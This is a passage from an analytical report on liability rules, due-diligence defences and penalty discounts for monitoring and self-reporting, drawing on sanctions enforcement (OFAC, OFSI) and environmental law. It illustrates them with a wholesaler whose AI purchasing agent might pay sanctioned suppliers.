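| £1 million fine, 50 percent discount for monitoring | £20,000 | £30,000 | Not monitoring |
| £1 million fine, full defence for monitoring | £20,000 | £15,000 | Monitoring |
| Composite regime: £5 million or £2 million | £100,000 | £75,000 | Monitoring |
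| Society's cost, including harm | £100,000 | £75,000 | Monitoring |

The last two rows match, which is the purpose of the design. The wholesaler now monitors, and it uses the agent only if it values the agent at more than £75,000 a year. It also has a reason to look for preventive measures that no court has considered, because each percentage-point cut in p saves it £10,000. Under a full defence, a firm that already satisfies the court gains nothing from doing more to prevent harm.

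The higher fine can be approximate, since any amount above £3.75 million would make monitoring the cheaper choice. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that courts can use a rough figure if they avoid setting it too low and can recognise good monitoring.

Reporting needs a separate calculation, because a firm decides whether to report only after it has found a violation. Suppose the manager has found a payment to a blocked company. The wholesaler will certainly pay £2 million if it reports the payment, and will pay £5 million if it keeps quiet and the authority finds out. Keeping quiet has the lower expected cost whenever the authority's chance of finding out is below 40 percent. If that chance were 25 percent, the higher fine would have to be at least £8 million to remove this advantage. The rest of the calculation depends on getting the incentive to report right, because a monitoring firm's chance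 of detection includes the violations it reports itself.

A regime with only two fines can also discourage firms that expect to fall short on one duty from meeting the other. A company that doubts its employees will pass on bad news may decide not to monitor either, because monitoring alone wouldn't lower its fine. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer separate reductions for monitoring and for reporting in many circumstances. They are wary of giving the full reduction only to firms that report a violation, because a company that monitored carefully and found nothing would then pay more than one that found something, and companies might overspend in a race to find violations before the authority does. Such a rule would, however, stop firms from getting the full reduction by pretending to have found nothing.

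Another option is to forbid the authority to use a firm's monitoring results against it, so that q stays at 20 percent. With a £1 million fine, the wholesaler still wouldn't monitor, because a £12,000 expected fine plus £15,000 for monitoring is more than £20,000. A £5 million fine would be enough to make it monitor. But Arlen and Kraakman find it hard to believe that companies would hand over evidence of their own violations and trust the authorities to ignore it.

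### The wider comparison and its assumptions

Arlen and Kraakman assess liability rules against five aims. In the table below, "duty-based liability" means that a firm pays only if it failed to take the measures the law expected of it. A full due-diligence defence has much the same effect, except that the firm must prove it took those measures.

| Aim | Strict liability without a defence | Duty-based liability | Composite regime |
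|---|---|---|---|
| The firm counts all the harm when deciding how much to do | Succeeds if the expected fine equals the harm | Falls short, since careful firms pay nothing | Succeeds |
| The firm disciplines employees who break the law | Succeeds on the same condition | Falls short, since a court would have to review each case | Succeeds |
| The firm takes preventive measures | Succeeds on the same condition | Usually falls short, since courts know less than the firm | Succeeds |
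| The firm monitors, investigates and reports | Often fails, since finding violations adds to fines | Succeeds if courts can recognise good policing | Succeeds on the same condition |
| Employees believe that the firm will do so | Fails where employees can't see the monitoring | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row is about bluffing. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, three employees break the law if they expect monitoring and five do if they don't. Suppose the firm announces monitoring and its employees believe it. The firm then expects to pay one and a half fines (three wrongs with a one-half chance of detection) plus the cost of monitoring if it does monitor, but only three-fifths of a fine if it doesn't. Strict liability without a defence therefore rewards paper compliance, in which a firm announces a monitoring programme but doesn't run it. Employees can work this out too and ignore the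 announcement.

Announcing that an AI purchasing agent will be monitored probably won't deter it, so monitoring is useful mainly for stopping repeated errors. Arlen and Kraakman accept that this benefit can give a firm a reason to monitor even without a defence, though perhaps not a large enough one. Bluffing about monitoring is therefore a smaller problem with AI agents than with employees, but firms are just as tempted to hide the violations they find.

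The paper's mathematical appendix makes the strong assumptions that firms care only about expected profit and can pay their fines, that employees break the law deliberately, that reporting costs nothing apart from its effect on liability, and that courts know how much monitoring is best. According to the paper, the basic structure also fits unintentional harm if the law makes firms strictly liable for it. That covers much of what AI agents might do, but it still depends on the assumptions about firms and courts.

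Cox mainly objects that managers do not calculate like this. He cites psychological research suggesting that people tend to ignore very unlikely events, and that managers take more risks when every safe option means missing a target. Without monitoring, the wholesaler has a 2 percent chance of a fine in any year. A purchasing manager under pressure to cut costs might treat that as zero, whether the fine was £1 million or £5 million. Cox concludes that better detection deters far more than larger sanctions do.

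The case for leaving some liability on careful firms also draws on work that doesn't assume people are purely calculating. *Battle for our Souls* (2023) starts from evidence that people care about others and decide mostly by intuition, but it still recommends corporate liability that removes the expected profit from misconduct and gets companies to detect and report it. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues on similar grounds that countries should not exempt a company from liability solely because it has adopted a compliance programme that looks effective.

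### Vague standards and paper programmes

A defence is worth less to a firm that can't tell whether a court will accept its precautions. Suppose the law offers a full defence against a £1 million fine, but the wholesaler might monitor properly and still fail to convince the judge. It will monitor only if its chance of convincing the judge is above 83 percent. This is the same figure as for the discount, because a risk-neutral firm values a five-in-six chance of paying nothing the same as a five-sixths cut in the fine.

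The problem gets worse if paper compliance sometimes succeeds. Suppose the court accepts genuine monitoring nine times in ten, but also accepts a folder of policies with no monitoring behind it four times in ten. The wholesaler's expected cost is then £18,000 if it monitors and £12,000, plus the price of the folder, if it doesn't. If the folder is cheap, the full defence leads to real monitoring only when the court rejects paper compliance more than 90 percent of the time. The composite regime needs a rejection rate of about 73 percent, because its higher fine makes relying on the folder riskier. It would still fail if judges could not tell monitoring from paperwork.

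According to Arlen and Kraakman, a 1986 article by Richard Craswell and John Calfee on uncertain legal standards established that a duty-based rule may fail to produce the right amount of care even if courts are correct on average. Some firms stop trying to meet a standard they may miss anyway, while others overspend because each extra precaution improves their odds in court. A very high fine makes overspending more likely, which is a drawback of the composite regime when the standard is vague.

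How much vagueness hurts firms also depends on how authorities enforce the rules. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) concludes that more uncertainty about the law or the facts hurts firms when authorities are more likely to pursue large departures from the rules than small ones. An authority with few staff might well enforce a monitoring duty this way.

Arlen and Kraakman think that courts can manage better than these problems suggest. A judge only needs to decide whether the firm left out a measure that was worth its cost, not what the ideal monitoring programme would have been. Reading the payment records costs £15,000 and prevents £40,000 of harm, so a wholesaler that didn't read them has breached its duty. But the judge would have to estimate the 10 percent and the 6 percent knowing that the incident had happened. The Canadian lawyers who complain about hindsight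 would expect those estimates to be too high.

Some precautions are also much easier to verify than others. Arlen and Kraakman contrast durable measures, such as a locked cabinet or a tape recorder, with those that depend on continuing human effort. A payment cap in the agent's settings is durable, and a court can check that it was there. Reading the logs takes continuing effort, and a court can't tell from a log file whether anyone read it attentively. If courts give credit for whatever is easiest to verify, deployers will add more caps and recordings but perhaps read the logs no more than before.

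A firm may also want to withhold its monitoring records from the court. Kraakman describes research by Chu and Qian showing that this incentive is strong where the firm is liable only if its employee was negligent. The reverse burden counters it by making gaps in the records count against the firm. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly argues that, in AI cases, missing evidence is not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

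### Firms that cannot pay the fine

A £5 million fine deters only a firm with something like £5 million to lose. If the wholesaler's assets are worth £1 million, it can't lose more than that under either branch of the composite regime. Its expected loss is then £20,000 without monitoring and £45,000 with it, including the cost of monitoring, the same as under a £1 million fine with no defence. The composite regime changes the firm's behaviour only if its assets exceed £3.75 million. A full defence does so once its assets are a little over £750,000, because the expected loss without monitoring only has to exceed the cost of monitoring.

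This is an important point in favour of a full defence for small deployers, and Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that duty-based rules may be better where firms risk insolvency. They cite another study by Cohen, in which about 36 percent of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and have little money. An AI agent may make the problem worse by repeating one mistake across many transactions before anyone stops it, so a firm with few assets could cause a very large loss.

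The threat of ruin may weaken prevention even in a firm that can pay. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm, such as the accountants Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring.

For firms short of money, Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government could periodically inspect monitoring programmes and penalise poor ones before any harm occurs. The penalty could then be small enough for the firm to pay. This amounts to direct regulation. Inability to pay is one of the four factors Shavell (1984) uses in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* to choose between regulation and liability. The others are whether the authority or the firm knows more about the risk, how likely the firm is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

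Insurance is another way to meet private claims for compensation, since an insurer can pay what the deployer cannot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes the liability system as operating in practice through insurance, and argues for making developers more liable for certain AI harms if insurers prove good at reducing them. Cox is more worried that insurance shields companies and managers from the consequences of misconduct. The effect on monitoring depends largely on whether the insurer can observe it and charge less for it. If every deployer pays the same premium, the insured wholesaler has even less reason to read its payment records.

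### Liability along the AI supply chain

Recent models of AI liability focus more on how responsibility is shared between firms than on the choice of defence. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), deployers that bear only part of the harm their systems cause check their systems' work too little. The shortfall is worse because each deployer's checking also produces tools and knowledge that others can use. The wholesaler bears 20 percent of the harm under a £1 million fine with no defence. If this share stayed at 20 percent, a higher fine would lead to more checking. Arlen's problem arises because monitoring itself raises the share, to 50 percent in the example, so the wholesaler pays for a larger share of a smaller harm.

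Moving liability to the developer may change safety spending less than expected. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a model provider that is liable for accidents involving the firms that build on its model. Extra liability raises safety spending directly, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money for safety. In one version of the model, the provider passes its liability on through higher access fees, and nobody's safety investment changes. A wholesaler that paid such a fee would have no extra reason to monitor unless monitoring lowered the fee.

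Putting weak duties on deployers alone carries a different risk, which is that developers may invest less in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator that sets minimum safety levels for a general-purpose developer, for the specialist firm that adapts its technology, or for both. In the model, a weak minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no minimum at all, because the developer can respond by cutting its own safety investment. The model covers safety standards rather than liability defences, but a lenient due-diligence defence for deployers could have a similar effect if developers came to rely on deployers' checks.

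## Sanctions law: care lowers the penalty but does not remove liability

Financial sanctions forbid a firm to pay, or handle money for, people and companies on a government's list, and usually the businesses they own. In the United States and Britain, a firm that breaches them is still liable under civil law even if it took precautions, but the authority may reduce the penalty or decide not to impose one because of them. How much a firm gains by monitoring depends on the size of the penalty and of the discount, and sanctions authorities publish both.

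### The American penalty matrix

Under American regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, OFAC may impose a civil penalty on anyone who violates sanctions, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. The maximum civil penalty per violation under the main sanctions statute is the greater of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) set the $377,700 figure. Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that the usual annual increase did not happen in 2026 because a government shutdown had stopped statisticians from publishing the price data needed to calculate it.

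OFAC works out a base penalty from two questions: whether the case is egregious, and whether the firm disclosed it voluntarily.

| | Firm disclosed the violation | Firm did not disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 per violation | An amount from a schedule, up to $377,700 per violation |
| Egregious | Half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

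Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export and sanctions penalties increased* describes the base penalties for disclosed cases, and OFAC's *Amendment of Applicable Schedule Amount* (2022) explains when the schedule applies. According to the *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, the schedule amount is $1,000 for a transaction below $1,000, $10,000 for one of at least $1,000 but below $10,000, and $25,000 for one of at least $10,000 but below $25,000. Disclosure can therefore reduce the base penalty by much more than half. For example, a firm that pays a listed supplier $1,000 has a base penalty of $500 if it discloses the payment and $10,000 if it doesn't.

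When OFAC decides whether a case is egregious, it gives most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of its conduct, according to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*. The firm's compliance programme is a separate factor, which can also move the final penalty away from the base amount. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) give no percentage for this factor, so a firm cannot estimate how much its monitoring would reduce a penalty. They do give percentages for disclosure, which takes at least 50 percent off, and for substantial cooperation without disclosure, which generally takes off 25 to 40 percent.

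A disclosure doesn't count as voluntary if a bank blocked the payment and filed the required report with OFAC, even if the firm reported first. OFAC set this rule because it wants to reward only information it would not otherwise have received. Banks, importers and securities firms each complained that the rule singled out their industry.

In 2019 Apple paid OFAC, the American sanctions regulator, $466,912 because its screening software, which compares names with the sanctions list, had failed to match a Slovenian app developer listed as "SIS d.o.o." with the "SIS DOO" in Apple's records. OFAC counted 47 apparent violations, worth about $1.15 million in total. Because Apple had disclosed them and the case was not egregious, the base penalty was half that value, and Apple paid 81 percent of it. e.l.f. Cosmetics, which had no adequate compliance programme, paid only 45 percent of its base penalty.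 Apple is a much larger and more sophisticated company, which counts against it under the guidelines, and two settlements can't show how OFAC weighs compliance programmes in general. But the comparison gives managers little reason to expect a large discount for screening.

The other case, described in *New OFSI Decision Gives Best Guidance Yet On Sanctions Due Diligence* (Bryant, 2026), involved an unnamed bank. The bank had put a customer on a "false hit list", which suppresses alerts about people whose names merely resemble those on the sanctions list. This customer really was under sanctions, but a licence allowed the bank to deal with it. When the licence expired, the bank left the customer on the false hit list and kept serving it. The wholesaler's list of approved suppliers could fail in the same way if nobody reviewed it.

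### Britain since June 2022

The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), part of the British Treasury, enforces financial sanctions. For breaches since 15 June 2022, it has to show only that the breach more likely than not happened. It no longer has to show that the firm knew or had reasonable cause to suspect that it was in breach. What the firm knew or should have known still affects how serious the case is, according to OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance* (2026). The change does not apply to criminal prosecutions.

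Under the February 2026 guidance, OFSI rates how severe the breach was and how the firm behaved, then combines the ratings to place the case at one of four levels of seriousness.

| | Mitigating conduct | Neutral conduct | Aggravating conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| Medium severity | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| High severity | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

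A Level 1 case usually ends in a private warning, and a Level 2 case in a published account of the breach without a fine. At Level 3, OFSI usually fines the firm, starting from a baseline of up to 75 percent of the legal maximum. It may refer Level 4 cases to criminal investigators, and if it imposes a fine itself, the baseline is usually 75 to 100 percent of the maximum. The legal maximum is £1 million or half the value of the breach, whichever is greater.

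For a breach of medium severity, good conduct can move the case from Level 3 to Level 2 and so remove the fine. Care then works almost like a defence, except that OFSI keeps its discretion and will probably publish the firm's name. For a severe breach, care only reduces the fine.

When a firm misjudges who owns or controls a business, OFSI also places the burden on the firm to prove that it made appropriate checks and reached a reasonable conclusion in good faith. If the relationship continues, OFSI expects the firm to repeat the checks. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) adds that OFSI looks at how well a firm's controls work, not only at whether it has them. This should make controls that exist only on paper less useful to a firm, if OFSI can distinguish them from controls that work.

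Three discounts can reduce the baseline penalty. A firm can earn up to 30 percent for disclosing the breach and cooperating, and up to 20 percent for an "early account", in which it investigates itself and gives OFSI a full report, usually within six months. Settling within the time limit earns another 20 percent, but the firm gives up its right to appeal. OFSI adds the percentages together, so the largest possible reduction is 70 percent.

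Before February 2026, prompt and complete disclosure alone could earn a 50 percent discount on the penalty in a case OFSI classed as serious. WilmerHale's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance and Enforcement Update* (2026) warns that smaller discounts and higher penalties may discourage self-reporting, on which OFSI's recent cases have depended. This worry seems reasonable. A firm can still get 50 percent by disclosing and settling, but it must now give up the right to contest the findings.

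OFSI also plans to raise the maximum penalty to £2 million or the full value of the breach, whichever is greater. Ashurst (2026) reports that OFSI confirmed the plan in January 2026, but that the change requires legislation. A&O Shearman's *OFSI updates financial sanctions enforcement framework* describes the timing as uncertain and notes concern that the increase would be disproportionate for smaller firms.

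European Union law is more lenient. Under Regulation 269/2014, one of the EU's main sanctions laws on Russia, a firm is not liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that its actions would breach the rules. According to the preamble to amendments of June 2024, a firm cannot rely on this protection if it failed to make simple checks. This protection is close to a due-diligence defence, but it depends on what the firm had reason to suspect, not on its precautions as a whole. Monitoring can therefore weaken a firm's defence, because an alert that nobody follows up is itself a reason to suspect a breach.

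### How British firms came to pay

An alert of this kind counted against Bank of Scotland. In February 2023, a person on the British sanctions list opened an account there with a passport that spelled their name slightly differently from the list. The bank's sanctions software raised no alert, but a second system, which looks for politicians and other prominent people, recognised the name. An employee reviewed that alert on 20 February and found that the customer had been under sanctions. The employee wrongly concluded that Britain had lifted them, when only the EU had. The bank's instructions did not require staff to pass every possible sanctions match to the specialist team. Another £75,000 went into the account before the bank restricted it on 24 February.

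OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Bank of Scotland treats the review as an aggravating factor, because from that day evidence from the bank's own check gave it reasonable cause to suspect a breach. OFSI halved the penalty from £320,000 to £160,000 after the bank promptly disclosed the breaches. The payments totalled only £77,383.

Apple's Irish subsidiary had no such warning. In June and July 2022 it made two payments totalling £635,619 to Okko, a Russian streaming service. Britain had sanctioned Okko's owner on 29 June, the day before the first payment. Apple's checks relied mainly on what developers certified about themselves and on ownership data from outside companies, which had missed a recent change in Okko's ownership that the press had reported.

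OFSI accepted in its *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) that Apple's subsidiary had no intent, knowledge or cause to suspect a breach, but still set a baseline penalty of £600,000. The subsidiary paid £390,000 after discounts for disclosure and settlement. This was OFSI's third-largest fine at the time, according to Steptoe's *OFSI makes first use of new settlement mechanism* (2026). The EU rule might have protected the company, though a strict authority could have treated a press search as a simple check that the company should have made.

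WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) points out that OFSI also fined a bank in May 2026 over what were probably the same two payments. The bank had screened Okko, but its supplier's data did not include Okko's owner. Buying data from a specialist did not shift the blame in either case. OFSI holds that a firm remains responsible for compliance work it delegates, so deployers that rent an AI agent should expect the same treatment.

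A firm's knowledge still affects the size of the penalty. Sabre Global Technologies supplied services to Ural Airlines after Britain sanctioned the airline in May 2022. Duane Morris's *UK* (2026) reports that Sabre's lawyers had told it about the listing the same day. Sabre paid a fine of £1,000,921, although the value at stake was about £744,000, not much more than in Apple's case, and its bank froze the airline's payments. Steptoe's *OFSI imposes Russia-related civil monetary penalty on Sabre Global Technologies Limited* (2026) adds that Sabre looked for other ways to receive the money, which OFSI considered circumvention. That probably explains much of the difference between the two companies' fines.

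Citibank's London branch paid the largest penalty in 2026, for processing 970 payments worth £19.7 million that breached sanctions, most of them in the months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) for Citibank describes software that failed to match "Sovcomflot", a Russian shipping company on the sanctions list, with "PAO Sovcomflot" in the bank's records, although "PAO" is only a Russian company prefix. Elsewhere in the bank, the software raised so many alerts that some waited several weeks for a human decision. A deployer that relies on employees to read an agent's alerts could face the same delays.

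Wise and Freeman report in *Citibank's London unit fined £4.7m for breaching Russia sanctions* that OFSI found the bank did not intend to undermine sanctions but should have known or suspected that it was in breach. Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI penalizes Citibank £4.7 million for Russia sanctions breaches* (2026) gives the baseline penalty as £7.89 million. This is 80 percent of half the total value, within the range for Level 4 cases. A 20 percent discount for disclosure and cooperation and another 20 percent for settling reduced the penalty to £4.73 million.

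Some firms with flawed controls are not fined. Vanquis Bank had advance notice that Britain was about to sanction a suspected customer, but it dealt with the screening alert late and the customer withdrew cash. HSF Kramer's *OFSI imposes monetary penalty and issues disclosure notice* reports that OFSI published the breach without a fine.

### Enforcement by year

OFSI's *Financial sanctions enforcement* lists its published decisions up to March 2026. The 2026 figures below also include Sabre, Citibank, the bank in the Okko case and a school in Croydon. OFSI fined the school £140,000 in November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI fines Russell School Trust £140,000 for Russia sanctions breaches* (2026).

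| Year | Firms and organisations fined | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 | £161,341 |
| 2020 | 1 (Standard Chartered) | £20.47 million |
| 2021 | 2 | £86,393 |
| 2022 | 2 | £45,000 |
| 2023 | 0 | £0 |
| 2024 | 1 | £15,000 |
| 2025 | 4 | £922,750 |
| 2026 | At least 6 | More than £6.4 million |

American totals are much larger and just as uneven. OFAC collected about $1.5 billion in 2023, nearly all of it from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and British American Tobacco, and less than $50 million in 2024.

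Fines are rare in Britain. WilmerHale reports that OFSI has worked on more than 1,400 enforcement cases since 2021. Its list for 2021 to March 2026 contains 11 fines and three breaches published without a fine. That is about one public decision per hundred cases.

Comparing the years before and after June 2022 shows that the new rule lets OFSI fine more firms, but not that the rule works. In April 2022, Apple's subsidiary made two payments similar to the ones OFSI penalised. They were worth £1.16 million, nearly twice as much as the penalised payments, but OFSI did not treat them as breaches because they came before the change.

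The comparison can't show whether firms became more careful. Britain imposed large new sanctions packages on Russia in the same year, so there were many more ways to commit a breach. Cases also take a long time. Apple disclosed its payments in October 2022 and paid in March 2026, and one of the 2025 fines was for breaches of regulations made in 2014. More fines could result from more breaches, better detection or cases being easier for OFSI to prove. A better test would measure something that doesn't depend on enforcement, such as how often invented names get past screening software, and compare British firms with firms in EU countries that kept the older standard.

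### Dropping lawful customers

A bank has a reason to refuse anyone who looks risky if it can be penalised for serving a prohibited customer but not for turning away a lawful one. *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits*, a 2017 survey by Eckert, Guinane and Hall, found that about two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, affecting 37 percent, while 6 percent had lost an account. The survey covered banks' reactions to money-laundering and terrorist-financing rules as well as sanctions, so it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from sanctions liability.

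Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled a related problem in money-laundering law. When fines for failing to report a suspicious transaction are very high, banks report too many harmless transactions, and the authority can no longer pick out the important reports. His remedy includes lower fines, contrary to the usual advice to raise fines where detection is poor.

The Citibank decision gives banks another reason for caution. At first, when staff escalated an account with a possible link to a listed person for a final decision, they had to request a restriction on it. In May 2022, struggling with the number of alerts, the bank told them to request one only if they had evidence that the listed person owned at least half of the business. OFSI criticised the change because it left more accounts unrestricted for longer during slow investigations. The criticism is fair given the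 bank's backlog, but the earlier policy could leave a lawful business without access to its money until the bank cleared it.

An AI purchasing agent would make it even easier to refuse suppliers. The wholesaler could tell it to avoid every supplier whose name resembles one on the sanctions list, or every supplier from certain countries, and honest suppliers would never learn why the orders had stopped. A full due-diligence defence would reduce the temptation to do this, because a wholesaler that properly investigated a doubtful supplier and was still deceived would owe nothing.

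### When the wholesaler's agent pays a listed supplier

Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes a single payment of $20,000 or £20,000 to a supplier on both the American and British sanctions lists. The screening software missed the supplier because of a prefix in its name, and nobody at the wholesaler suspected anything.

Under American law, the schedule amount for a $20,000 payment is $25,000, and the base penalty after disclosure is $10,000. In Britain, the maximum is £1 million, because half the payment is only £10,000. If OFSI considered the breach of medium severity and the wholesaler's conduct neutral, this would be a Level 3 case with a baseline of up to £750,000. The guidance doesn't fix the exact figure, but £300,000 is a plausible assumption, slightly below Bank of Scotland's £320,000.

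| | OFAC, not egregious | OFAC, egregious | OFSI, no settlement | OFSI, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler does not disclose | $25,000 | Up to $377,700 | £300,000 | £240,000 |
| Wholesaler discloses | $10,000 | $188,850 | £210,000 | £150,000 |

The British figures assume the full 30 percent reduction for disclosure, and no credit for cooperation where there was no disclosure. The American figures are base penalties, which OFAC can still adjust. If an American bank had blocked the payment and reported it, the wholesaler's own report would not count as voluntary, but substantial cooperation would typically reduce the $25,000 base penalty to between $15,000 and $18,750.

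In Britain, good supervision could lower the penalty more than disclosure would. If the wholesaler could prove that it had tested the software with altered names and checked new suppliers by other means, OFSI might rate its conduct as mitigating. The case would then fall to Level 2, which normally means publicity but no fine. OFAC would also consider the wholesaler's compliance programme, but the wholesaler could not know in advance how much this would reduce the penalty.

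The wholesaler still has to decide whether to report the payment. British law requires banks and certain other businesses to report suspected breaches, but a food wholesaler would not normally be one of them. If the wholesaler expects to settle either way, keeping quiet has the lower expected cost whenever OFSI's chance of finding out is below 62.5 percent. Under the American figures for a non-egregious case, the threshold is 40 percent, though it would fall below 3 percent if OFAC treated the silence as concealment and imposed the full $377,700. If Britain doubled its maximum and OFSI doubled the baseline to match, the wholesaler would pay twice as much whether it reported or was caught, but the threshold would stay at 62.5 percent.

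## Environmental law: open defences, prescribed inquiries and self-reporting

A firm that breaches sanctions gets credit for having taken care only at the authority's discretion. Environmental law makes that credit more certain. In Canada, a polluter that proves it took care is acquitted, and a judge decides what counts as care. Under American clean-up law, a regulation lists the checks that a buyer of contaminated land must make to avoid paying for the clean-up. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also waives part of the fine for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. These arrangements are decades old, so researchers have had time to study how firms respond.

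### Canada's open defence

The *Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999* (Department of Justice Canada, 1999) is Canada's main federal pollution statute. Except for a few listed offences, it protects anyone accused of an offence who "exercised all due diligence to prevent its commission". The provision does not say what diligence consists of, so judges rely on the factors from earlier cases.

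Defendants raise due diligence more often than any other defence, according to Vanderhoek's chapter in *Environment in the Courtroom*, which is written largely for prosecutors. Their success rate is harder to establish. OHS Insider's *The Insider's 7th Annual Due Diligence Scorecard* counted eight prosecutions since September 2011 whose outcome depended on the defence, and labelled them safety cases. The defence failed more often than it succeeded, as in earlier years. The next two editions counted ten environmental prosecutions since June 2012 and five since September 2013.

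These numbers are too small to give a reliable success rate, and the cases are not typical. Keen and colleagues note that most environmental charges end in a guilty plea and a fine. Investigators also often collect evidence about a company's care while investigating the offence, so prosecutors may never charge the most careful companies. The defence could therefore influence many firms even though few win a trial with it.

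Defendants can win by presenting detailed evidence of a working system. ControlChem, a company in Ontario, faced charges after a chemical reached a creek through a storm sewer and made the water acidic enough to kill fish. It used much of a ten-day trial in 2015 to present its environmental management system, and Mondaq's *Robust Environmental Management System Serves to Fully Absolve Defendant* reports that it was cleared. A fishing captain won with much less evidence. His crew had followed his instructions for well over a year before they disobeyed, and the judge thought he could reasonably expect them to continue. A deployer could make the same argument about an AI agent with a good record, although the record would be weaker evidence if the developer had since updated the model.

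Brookfield Gardens, a farm on Prince Edward Island, sprayed pesticides a few days before heavy rain washed them into a river. It was acquitted at trial but lost on appeal. The farm had checked the weather forecast, measured the distance to the water and planted a strip of grass as a buffer. After spraying, someone had driven around the field twice without getting out of the truck. The law firm Siskinds drew lessons from the acquittal about what evidence helps a defendant, but the appeal judge called the farm's evidence "scant to say the least", partly because the farm did more to prevent runoff in its other fields. A deployer that monitors one agent closely and neglects another could face the same comparison.

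The aluminium producer Rio Tinto Alcan lost its case because it lacked written records. During an emergency repair to the power grid in 2011, it cut the flow of water through its hydroelectric station. The river below fell by 40 centimetres in half an hour, stranding young salmon. The company had planned around an endangered fish, the eulachon, but the judge found that it had made no effort to protect the salmon. Keen and colleagues, one of whom works for the company, say that it had considered other options but had no documents from the time to show that those options were impossible.

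Good conduct after an offence does not establish a due-diligence defence. A crab fisher set his traps too close to a closed area, and they drifted into it. He contacted the fisheries department the next day, and the trial judge acquitted him partly for that. The appeal court overturned the acquittal because diligence has to concern preventing the offence. Canada relies on separate offences to enforce reporting. In one Alberta case, the owners and operators of a building had to report any spill above 50 litres immediately. They waited two hours after discovering the leak before working out its size, and a court convicted them of reporting late.

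Advisers can also be convicted. The engineering consultancy Gemtec recommended a plan for closing a landfill in Moncton, New Brunswick, under which polluted water continued to flow into a river. It then oversaw the laying of about 400 metres of pipe that drained the water into a creek. Vanderhoek describes this as the first conviction of an engineering consultancy for advice that led its client to break federal environmental law. Gemtec argued that it had met the province's requirements, but the judge asked only whether it had taken reasonable steps to avoid the federal offence. Under a similarly worded law, a firm that sets up AI agents for deployers could be liable for recommending a careless arrangement.

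Executives also have a personal reason to ask how the system is working. McCarthy Tétrault's *Environmental Prosecutions in Canada* warns that directors and officers are increasingly exposed to liability, even for circumstances they did not know about.

### From an open standard to a list of checks

Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by spelling out what a careful person would do. Canada's Atlantic fishery rules let a crew keep some undersized herring if it caught them by accident and they number no more than 10 percent of the longer fish. The crew must calculate the percentage from at least four samples of 50 or more fish. A Nova Scotia court treated this provision as a ready-made due-diligence defence. It convicted the defendants because they had offered no evidence of diligence.

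American clean-up law went much further in this direction. The Superfund law of 1980 can make the current owner of contaminated land pay to clean it up, even if someone else dumped the waste decades earlier. In 1986 Congress protected buyers who had made "all appropriate" inquiries and had no reason to suspect contamination, but it left the details vague. ASTM International, a private standards body, published a standard procedure for these inquiries in 1993. In 2002 Congress extended protection to buyers who know that the land is contaminated. It also told EPA to write a rule on what the inquiry must include, and made the ASTM standard the interim test. EPA's rule took effect in 2006 and accepts inquiries that follow the ASTM standard, so buyers can show the care the law requires by following a private body's technical document. EPA has since updated the rule to keep pace with changes to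 the standard.

The buyer hires an environmental professional, who interviews owners and occupants, studies historical and government records, and inspects the site. The inquiry does not normally include soil sampling. Its main parts must be completed less than 180 days before the sale closes.

A buyer can find out in advance what this inquiry will cost and has less reason to fear that a judge will fault it in hindsight. But the buyer also chooses and pays the professional, and may want the cheapest report that satisfies the rule. EPA's Inspector General examined 35 such reports from federally funded projects in 2011 and found that none contained all the required documentation. EPA had relied on the professionals' own declarations that they had followed the rule. The completeness of the documentation does not prove whether a report missed contamination, so a better test of quality would compare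 the reports with what was later found in the soil.

An inquiry before purchase also can't show how the owner will behave afterwards. Buyers who want protection have to take reasonable steps to deal with contamination on the site. In 2013 a federal appeals court refused protection to Ashley II, which had bought part of a former fertiliser plant in Charleston, South Carolina, because it had failed to clean out and fill old sumps there. If lawmakers gave AI deployers a safe harbour for checking an agent before deployment, they would need to impose a similar duty afterwards, especially since an agent's behaviour can change much faster than the condition of a plot of land.

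### Liability and toxic spills

Superfund deals with the most contaminated sites, and most states have passed smaller versions of it for other sites. Some of these state laws make polluters liable without proof of fault, while others require proof of negligence. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it in 1995. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, used these differences to test whether strict liability reduces toxic spills. They compared strict liability with negligence, so their study does not directly test a due-diligence defence, which lies between the two.

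Alberini and Austin followed the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1987 to 1995. They measured severity by the number of people injured each year in chemical spills at plants, because the spill reports often left out the quantity released. The average was about 13 injuries per state per year, but the number varied greatly between states. Their model controlled for the number of large and small plants, the amount of hazardous waste, population density and other features of each state.

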